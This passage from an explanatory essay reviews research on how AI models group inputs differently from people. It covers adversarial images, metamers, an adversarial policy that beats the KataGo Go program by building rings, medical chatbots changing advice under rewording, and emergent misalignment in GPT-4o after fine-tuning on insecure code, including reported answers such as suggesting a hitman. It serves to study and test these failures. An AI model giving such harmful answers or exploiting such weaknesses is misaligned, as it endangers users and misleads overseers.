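where xᵢ and xⱼ are their embeddings and A_c is a matrix that a small network produces from the context image. In a simplified version, the first number in each embedding says how animal-like an image is and the second how vehicle-like. Let the dog be (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the horse and cart (1, 1.2). Without context, the horse and cart score 1 with the dog and 1.2 with the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of the first number and halves that of the second, the scores become 2 and 0.6 and the canoe is the odd one out.

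Context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%, and it helped models whether or not they had already gone through AligNet. The test's design made some improvement likely. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one the person had not chosen, which counted as the odd one out. The right answer therefore depended on the central picture, which the model with fixed similarities never received.

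### Adversarial examples: alike to people, different to the model

These scores all come from photographs that were not chosen to make the model fail, but an attacker can design an image to exploit the model.

An adversarial example is an input with a change so small that people barely notice it, but which makes the model give a wrong answer. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, define it as x + δ, where x is the original image and the attacker chooses δ to

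maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the label of the original image, L measures how far the model's output is from that label, and ε limits the size of the change. With the most common kind of limit, an ε of 4/255 means no colour value can change by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The main defence is adversarial training, which includes such attacked images in the training data. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four of the most resistant ImageNet classifiers, all trained this way. The best classified 79.7% of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.3% when AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, could change each colour value by up to 4. The weakest classifier's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 42.2%.

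The best classifier classified about 174 photographs correctly until an attacker made a tiny change to each. An overseer who had seen the correct answers would naturally have inferred that the classifier would also get a nearly identical copy right. The model's own grouping explains these failures better than low average accuracy does, since the model got every original right and each altered copy fell on the other side of a boundary that people do not see. But the attack searches for the worst change within the limit, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary photograph would cause such an error.

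### Does resistance to attack make a classifier more human?

Adversarial training stops many small changes to a picture from altering a classifier's answer, so it might also bring the classifier's categories closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues tested this by using an image generator to search for pictures that one classifier confidently put in one category and a second classifier put in another, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

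The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four classifiers, tested on pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree, predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. The design partly forces this result, because the two classifiers always gave different answers and people had to choose one of those answers. Each human answer therefore matched exactly one classifier, and the average across the four had to be about 50%. But the design did not require all four scores to be close to 50%. If one classifier had divided the categories as people do, it would have scored well above 50% and the others below.

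Seventeen classifiers that the researchers had not used to make the pictures provide better evidence. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures came from a search for disagreement between similar models.

Hoak and colleagues tested whether models that resemble people are harder to attack. Across 118 vision models, average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7% under the weakest attack, and the relationship was not statistically significant under stronger ones. Some individual tests predicted resistance much better, especially those that measure whether a model relies on shape or texture. Resistance to attack may therefore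 depend more on which human traits a model shares than on its average similarity to people.

### Metamers: alike to the model, different to people

Two inputs are metamers if they are physically different but an observer, whether a person or a model, cannot tell them apart. To make one for a model, researchers choose a photograph and a layer, then adjust another image until its activations at that layer match the photograph's. Every later layer works only from those activations, so the model must give the same answer for both images. For example, if a layer recorded only average brightness, a photograph of a cat and a plain grey square could be metamers.

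Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for models of vision and hearing and asked people to identify them. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes the results. People could still recognize some of the images made to match early layers, but those made to match late layers looked like noise, and people identified them at close to chance. For sounds, people had to identify a word from 793 options, where guessing is right about 0.13% of the time, and their accuracy also collapsed on metamers from late layers.

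Here the mismatch is reversed. An overseer who had seen the model recognize a cat would not infer that it gives the same answer to an image that looks like static. The researchers made each image to match the model's activations, so ordinary error is an implausible explanation. The experiment therefore shows that the model groups the two together, although such images are unlikely to turn up by accident.

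Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable to people than any other method that Feather and colleagues tried, but a gap between human and model recognition remained. Much of that gap seems specific to each model. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), people are more likely to recognize a model's metamers if other models recognize them too, and metamers made to match several models at once are easier for people to identify. An overseer could therefore run a second, differently trained model on the same input and check any case where the two outputs differ, though matching outputs would not guarantee that a person would agree.

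### Were the human-aligned models tested on these images?

The robustness tests reported for AligNet include ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that many models misclassify but people can usually identify. Researchers call these photographs "natural adversarial examples". AligNet improved accuracy on them by up to 9.5 percentage points, but one standard classifier still got only 15% of them right, and SigLIP got 37%. On blurred or noisy images and on drawings, results improved slightly on average but got slightly worse for the SigLIP models. The reported tests do not include metamers or images optimized to fool the model.

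There is little reason to assume AligNet would remove the other failures. Its training compares ordinary photographs with each other, and does not train the model to treat a photograph and a slightly altered copy alike, or to distinguish a photograph from static. Random testing could also miss such failures. If a model went wrong on one in a million small variations of a picture, a test of 10,000 random variations would have about a 1% chance of finding an error, while an attacker who searches systematically might find one quickly. Researchers have also used this kind of search against a superhuman Go program.

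AligNet could still help indirectly, for example if it made models rely less on texture. Researchers could settle the question because the aligned models are public. They could attack each model before and after AligNet, with the same limit on changes to the image, and ask people to identify metamers from both versions.

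## Go: a superhuman program that misjudges circular groups

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022, researchers found that it loses to a very weak opponent that steers it into building a ring of stones. The opponent makes only legal moves. Human players can see the danger that KataGo misses, whereas adversarial images rely on changes that people barely notice.

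### Groups, liberties and rings

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

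Sometimes a group forms a ring, usually around a small enemy group. Rings follow the same capture rules as other groups. If a ring of 20 stones has three liberties and its owner does nothing, the opponent needs three moves to capture it, just as with a line of 20 stones with three liberties. A human player judges the ring as they would any other group, by counting the empty points next to it.

### Why players trusted KataGo with rings

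KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" per move is roughly how many positions the search considers. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits per move.

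Professionals and amateurs had played against KataGo and analysed their own games with it since 2019. They saw it handle fights too complicated for any human, so it was natural to infer that it could also count the liberties of a circular group. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), an explainer for non-specialists, reports that its writer had been "utterly certain" that such programs had learned these basic concepts robustly. People drew similar conclusions about ChatGPT from its success on hard maths problems.

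Ordinary games were very unlikely to reveal the mistake. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates in a comment on the explainer that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights.

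The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. After the researchers blocked the trick and trained again, the adversary learned to capture circular groups. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
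|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. Ten million visits is an extreme setting that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helps because it can reach the capture before it happens on the board. However, the network's evaluations guide the search, and the adversary learned to set its traps earlier. In games the adversary won against ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games with much less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions that it could still have won, taken from games it lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

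The adversary is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. So KataGo didn't lose to a stronger player, and the adversary's 97.3% win rate against it is far too high to be chance.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on its server. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a top player almost unbeatable. The same method worked against Leela Zero,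 a separately trained program, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

### More than 99% sure of winning

For most of a typical game against the adversary, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the estimate passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began to surround KataGo's stones at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to finish. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved those stones with moves that the researchers say any human of its usual strength would find trivial.

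An overseer who checked KataGo's play only when it reported a close game would miss this mistake, because the same network that misjudges the circular group also estimates how close the game is.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations. The network processes the board in about 40 layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each point on the board.

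They took a position from a real game in which KataGo's ring was doomed, and changed the colour of one stone so that the ring no longer closed. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, although to a Go player the two positions were almost the same. The score moved by at most one point, every group had the same number of liberties and the same fate, and the best next moves were the same.

At layer 25 the activations for the two positions were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The researchers then gave the original position to a later version of KataGo, which had trained on examples of rings, and compared its activations with those of the earlier version. The largest differences were in the same channels. They also tried other pairs of positions:

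| Comparison | Difference in those channels at layer 26 |
|---|---|
| Doomed ring in a real game, closed or broken | Strong |
| Doomed ring in a constructed position, closed or broken | Strong |
| Safe ring, closed or nearly closed | Weaker but clear |
| Ring already broken in both positions | Nothing unusual |
| Same closed ring, before or after training on rings | Strong |

The fourth row is a control showing that moving a stone does not by itself produce the effect. In these examples, the network distinguishes positions by whether a ring closes, which should not affect how a player judges them. This explains the losses much better than low average accuracy could, since KataGo's average play is superhuman.

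The analysis doesn't show how the error arises. The earlier and later versions of KataGo already differed markedly by about layer 21, so the channels at layer 26 may only reflect a mistake made earlier. The researchers examined only a few positions, and they did not work out what the channels calculate or test whether changing them would make KataGo defend its rings.

### Counting the same liberties twice

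Wu's explanation starts from the network's design. KataGo was a convolutional network, so at each layer, each point on the board receives information only from nearby points. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. A stone might receive a count of three from the east, add one liberty of its own, and pass a count of four to the west.

In a straight line of 12 stones with three liberties, the counts that reach a middle stone with no liberties of its own from the two sides add up to three. This is correct because each count starts at an end of the line. If the 12 stones form a ring instead, the counts can keep going round. After 24 steps, each count has gone round twice and reached six, so the stone's total is 12. A group with 12 liberties is in little danger, so KataGo would play elsewhere.

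This simplifies Wu's proposal, but it shows how a method can be right for almost every group and badly wrong for rings. A correct method would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which is harder to learn. The two methods give the same answer in more than 99.9% of games, so learning the harder one would have improved the network's training results very little.

The explainer expresses doubt that this is the full explanation, because KataGo solves other problems in which a group surrounds an enemy group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, and that KataGo's error disappears when a position is edited to break the ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded. This supports the view that the ring itself causes the error, but it doesn't prove that double counting is the mechanism. Wu was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the shortage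 of examples were the main reasons.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the part about design by training a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of network in which any point can draw on information from any other point within a single layer. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits, and won two of three games against professionals. With twice that much search, it still lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it, which also captured rings. With 512 visits, it even lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo.

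The failure therefore doesn't require convolutions. KataGo may still double-count, and a transformer could learn a similar shortcut, but the shortage of rings in training now looks like the more general cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. Wu gives a similar explanation in later comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the transformer study. Self-play produces plenty of ordinary fights between large groups, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to fights that involve rings.

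### Patching by example

If the cause is a shortage of examples, adding some may help. In December 2022, Wu began using positions with a ring as the starting point for about 0.08% of KataGo's training games, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Many of the positions were contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties.

This worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo won all 400 games in one test where it used search. But each time researchers trained the adversary further against a patched version of KataGo, the adversary found new rings that KataGo misjudged.

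| KataGo version | Training on rings | New adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate against more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The table shows that more than a year of added examples had not removed the weakness. The rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that the patches made KataGo worse, because the adversaries had different amounts of training, and Wang and colleagues stopped the May 2023 run early for a conference deadline. Producing the May 2024 adversary from its May 2023 predecessor took about 290 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with more than 41,000 for KataGo itself.

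Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough method, in which KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. With enough search, KataGo learned to beat each new adversary, usually in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the final adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits per move.

The researchers also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training gave some protection. But the hardened version was a weaker player than the original KataGo, which won 66% of the games between them.

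### Why the patches did not carry over

The new rings differed from the earlier ones in ways that matter little to people. One adversary moved the ring from a corner to the middle of a side. Another built a larger, oblong ring, and a third kept the enemy group inside the ring very small. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can defend against all the main variants the same way, by capturing the group inside before the opponent captures the ring.

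In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some of the ways rings can vary, including the ring's size, whether it has an eye, how firmly its stones connect, whether the inner group is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Even ten such features with two settings each would combine into 1,024 kinds of ring. An adversary needs only one kind that works and has little reason to look for others, so each round of attack gives the defenders examples of only one or two kinds.

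A person who understands liberties can apply one rule to all of these rings. The patched networks seem to have learned narrower rules about the rings in their training, which fits Wu's early observations. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, posting as lightvector, reported that KataGo had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. A player who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still beat it.

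This makes it hard to tell when a patch has worked. KataGo's wins in all 400 games against the original adversary don't show that it now understood rings, because the untested rings look like the tested ones to a person but not to the network. Concluding that it did would repeat the kind of inference that had misled players before.

One of the new adversaries exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo to give away two stones in a shape where a player can normally capture one back at once. In these positions, the recapture would have repeated an earlier whole-board position, which the rules of Go forbid. Tseng and colleagues report that this "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the repetition rule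 was in force. This is the opposite mismatch, because the network treats a harmless exchange and a disastrous one alike, while a player who remembers the rule can tell them apart.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since begun moving to transformers. According to updates on its training site, a July 2026 release was the first to support these networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones. Self-play began switching to them in August, and a transformer is now the site's highest-rated network.

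Those ratings come from games between KataGo networks, in which dangerous rings are presumably still rare, so they provide little evidence about whether the weakness remains. The earlier experiment gives no reason to expect transformers alone to remove it. However, Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer for only 563 GPU-days and did not rule out that a much deeper one would do better. To find out whether the current network still has the weakness, researchers would need to train a new adversary against it, since the old adversaries would mainly test rings that KataGo has already encountered.

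## Medical questions: rewording that changes the advice

KataGo lost to an opponent that had searched for its weakness. Patients who write to a medical chatbot aren't trying to fool it, but they mistype, exaggerate, hesitate and mention details irrelevant to their treatment. A meaning-preserving change is one that people agree should not alter the right answer. An overseer who has checked a chatbot's advice on one message will naturally trust its advice on a version with only meaning-preserving changes.

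### Nine ways to change a patient's message

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes affect the advice. They used 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 cancer patient cases written by GPT-4, leaving out conditions for which gender matters medically, such as ovarian cancer. They changed each message in nine ways. In one patient's message about a rash, for example, "the past few days" became "the pastV feWw days" in the version with typing errors, and the version with a "colourful" tone began "Oh god".

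GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every message three times. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test, referral or other medical resource.

The researchers measured how often the advice differed between the original message and the changed one, then subtracted how often it differed between two answers to the original. The results are in percentage points, averaged across the four models.

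| Change to the message | Managing at home | Seeing a clinician | Tests or referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
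| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Changing the tone had the largest effect, but was also most likely to alter the meaning. The colourful versions were meant to include words such as "really" and "very", and a very bad headache may need more urgent care than a bad one. Extra spaces and capital letters don't change the symptoms described, so their smaller effects are better evidence of a mismatch between human and model similarity.

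The models wrongly advised patients to manage at home more often, by 1.8 to 5.9 percentage points depending on the change. Overall accuracy on these messages stayed the same, so an overseer who looked only at the average would have missed this. In a separate test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases presented as written descriptions or conversations. There, each of the seven changes tested lowered accuracy by an average of 5 to 9 percentage points.

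### Which patients the changes affected most

The models made the most consequential errors more often for women than for men. Under most of the changes, advice about seeing a clinician shifted more for women, and the models more often wrongly told them not to go. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but the models more often told women who needed care to manage at home. Gourabathina and colleagues found about 7% more errors for women than for men when they added extra spaces to the questions.

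The changes were also meant to represent other groups, including people with limited English, health anxiety or little experience with technology. But the researchers imitated these patients' writing instead of collecting it. Randomly inserting or replacing letters at 3% of positions is a poor imitation of how someone writes in a second language, so the study can't show how much worse the advice is for these groups.

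The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right only 55% of the time, yet advice still differed between patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. But the guesses may partly reflect the illness. GPT-4 gave no urgent advice to any of the cancer patients it guessed were women, so differences in severity could explain some of the gap.

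*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) gives more direct evidence of what happens inside models. It located activations that encode a patient's gender in three open models and found that altering them changed predictions such as the patient's risk of depression. Gender therefore affects how these models group patients, although it can be a legitimate clue to depression risk. The study did not look for a similar mechanism behind the effects of spaces or typing errors.

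### How clinicians judged the same messages

In the original study, clinicians judged only some of the unchanged messages, so the study couldn't show whether they would have ignored the changes. In two follow-up studies, people with medical training judged both changed and unchanged messages, but nobody saw two versions of the same case.

For Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, these people were 36 medical students. The study measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the advice on the original message reveals about the advice on the changed one:

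MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here a and b are the yes-or-no answers to the two versions. The students scored higher than the models, which the researchers took to mean that the students' advice was more stable.

But this measure gives low scores to constant answers. A model that recommends tests to everyone never changes its advice, but its mutual information is 0, the lowest possible score. Someone who recommends tests in half of cases, and always gives both versions the same answer, scores log 2, or 0.69. The models in this study almost always recommended tests and almost never advised managing at home, so we can't conclude from their low scores that rewording affected them more.

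Rewording can also affect people more than models. When GPT-4 turned case descriptions into conversations or summaries, the students changed their advice more often than the models did. The students were much more likely to recommend managing the condition at home when they read summaries, possibly because the summaries left out important details.

The second follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared models with ten physicians who had an average of 12 years' experience. It tested changes of gender and tone, but not typing errors or spacing. It counted the majority view of three physicians on the original message as the right answer for every version. GPT-4o matched that answer 91.7% of the time on the original messages, slightly more than the physicians' average of 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and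 by 16 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

To check whether rewriting had changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. Averaged over the four changes, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. It fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on the original messages. The physicians' accuracy changed little, rising by 0.8 points, largely because the analysis included only cases in which their majority advice stayed the same.

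This is the best evidence that the models responded to differences that physicians set aside, because random variation alone should not make accuracy lower on the changed messages than on the originals. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a change of tone could still have made a patient seem somewhat sicker without changing the physicians' yes-or-no decision.

### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

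In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues changed the answer options instead of the patient's words. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them.

On those 68 questions, accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for OpenAI's o3-mini, both of which reason at length before answering. It fell from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B, and by 26 to 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

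Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the original question only requires the model to recognize the best treatment, while the new one requires it to decide that every treatment listed is wrong. Suppose a student recognizes the right answer 95% of the time and can rule out any given wrong option 90% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the student can rule out all three wrong options about 73% of the time (0.9³). The student's score could therefore fall by about 22 points even if they don't rely on familiar answer patterns.

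The study discarded 32 of the 100 questions because the clinician did not confirm the new answer, which also suggests that the substitution changes more than the wording. The study had no human test-takers, so we don't know how much doctors' scores would have fallen. The results show that success on the standard format doesn't guarantee success on the altered one, but they are weaker evidence of a similarity mismatch than a change in advice caused by extra spaces.

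### Sending the identical message again

A model's advice can also change when the wording stays the same. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 ChatGPT models the same 45 real descriptions of symptoms ten times each. For 44% of the descriptions, o4-mini-high gave the right advice in some runs and the wrong advice in others. Agreement between runs, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.65 for GPT-5 with reasoning to 0.97 for GPT-4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 with reasoning and 0.93 without it.

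Models also varied in their treatment decisions for cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, repeated answers differed from the first in 13% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 23% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* found that individual models changed their recommendations up to 40% of the time, although it deliberately used four cases without a clear right answer.

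*The Medium is the Message* subtracted this variation, but its method can misstate the size of an effect. Suppose a model advises a patient to stay at home with probability p after the original message and q after the changed one. Two answers to the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and answers to the two versions differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the first from the second leaves

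(q − p)(1 − 2p)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the result is 34% − 18% = 16 points. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.9, it is 34% − 42% = −8 points. The probability changes by 20 points in both cases, but the results differ in size and sign. A positive result still shows that there is an effect, because the result would be zero if p and q were equal, but it doesn't measure the effect's size. Repeating both versions and subtracting the average of their two repeat rates would leave (p − q)², which is 4 points in both cases. A small excess can therefore accompany a substantial change in what a patient is likely to hear.

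The study's appendix reports another test at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove most random variation. The test is inconclusive because the baseline is 0% in the text but 24% in the table. With a 24% baseline, extra spaces would add less than 1 percentage point.

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave each model summaries of clinical trials and asked about a treatment in a positive or a negative way, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then recorded the conclusion in each answer.

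Two answers to the same positive question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one answer was to a positive question and the other to a negative one. The gap of about 4 points was statistically significant and similar in technical and plain language.

In four-turn conversations, the gap grew to almost 8 points. The user in those conversations also mentioned friends' experiences and thanked the model for advice it might not have given, so they tested the model's resistance to persuasion as well as its sensitivity to wording.

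The average cosine similarity between paired answers was at most 0.03 lower for the reworded questions than for the repeated ones. An overseer who compared only the answers' embeddings could therefore have missed that the conclusions had changed.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), two models wrote the patients' messages, and the chatbots' mean accuracy differed by only 0.8 points between the two sets of messages. The chatbots' answers were also highly stable when the researchers sent the same message again. But a similar average doesn't show that each patient received the same advice. If one wording corrects five answers out of 100 and spoils five others, accuracy stays the same while ten patients receive different advice.

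The effect of wording therefore persists in some models from late 2025, but it is modest compared with the variation between answers to identical requests. None of these newer tests covers typing errors or extra spaces, the cleanest changes in the 2025 study, so those still need to be tested again on current models.

### Could faulty scoring explain the changes?

*POSIX* (2024) proposed an index of models' sensitivity to rewording that preserves the user's intent, because standard benchmarks mostly ignored it. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A scoring program that expects "B" may mark a model wrong for writing out the correct option in full.

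The study tested seven models with 12 versions of each benchmark's instructions. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, had a standard deviation of 0.28 across versions under the usual automatic scoring. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another model judged whether the answers meant the same as the correct one. Automated judges can also be sensitive to wording, but human raters largely agreed with this one.

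The human ratings also show some remaining sensitivity. Only 73% of questions received the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 versions. This figure exaggerates the instability, since one different result out of 12 breaks the agreement. The reported agreement score of 0.81 implies that two versions typically gave different verdicts on at most about 9% of questions. Random sampling doesn't explain these differences, because the models always chose their most probable next word.

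Hua and colleagues make a strong case against many older benchmark results, but their argument explains less of the medical findings. Their study varied the instructions, not the patient's description. In *The Medium is the Message*, a model extracted the advice from free text and the researchers checked the extractions by hand. Yun and colleagues used the same automated judge for repeated and reworded questions, so random scoring errors should affect both rates. If the framing of the answers influenced the judge, it could still bias the comparison.

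### What a clean exam result shows

In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. An overseer can reasonably conclude that these models know a lot of medicine. But people who write exams for humans assume that the candidate can also understand an anxious or badly typed message. The questions test medical knowledge, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models respond to different styles of writing.

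Exams can also leave out the decision that matters in practice. In the study by Kopka and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave the right advice on where to seek care only about 52% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes were overcautious, recommending more urgent care than the patient needed. Its answers were fairly consistent, so random variation explains little of the error. Rewording doesn't explain it either, because each case had only one version.

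Before approving a chatbot for patients, an overseer could have people describe the same cases in their own words and send each version to the chatbot several times. Clinicians who have seen only one version of each case could then judge whether the differences in wording justify different advice.

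## Fine-tuning: training on insecure code that spreads to other topics

Some medical chatbots gave different advice on messages that clinicians treated alike. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a small, chosen set of examples, can reveal the opposite mismatch, because a change developers make on one subject can carry over to subjects that people consider unrelated.

In the best-known case, which researchers call emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it give harmful answers on subjects that seem unrelated.

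### Bad code, then bad advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't warn the user. In one, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

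The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, as the researchers expected. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model.

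The rate depends heavily on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. On the selected questions, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar misalignment.
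- Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class.
- Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply, but it did not start giving harmful answers to harmless questions.

The second control is the most informative because the assistant's code is the same and only the user's request differs, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. Sinister vocabulary cannot explain it either. A referee suggested that explanation in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, and Betley and colleagues replied that their filtered dataset never contains "kill" or "exploit" and has "payload" in only five of its 6,000 examples. They conclude that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply.

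After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, its answers to everyday questions were no longer reliably harmless. An overseer would naturally have expected them to stay harmless, because the model had answered such questions harmlessly before and the new training data contained only code. Low average ability can't explain the change, since the original model never gave a misaligned answer to these questions and the secure-code control ruled out fine-tuning in general as the cause.

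### Whether experts expected it

Owain Evans, who supervised the project by Betley and colleagues, said that the team surveyed researchers before releasing its results in 2025, and that these researchers, who had not seen the results, did not expect them. He was answering readers who called the outcome obvious, in an exchange that appears in the blog post *on emergent misalignment*. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he calls it a "little survey" and adds that he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect.

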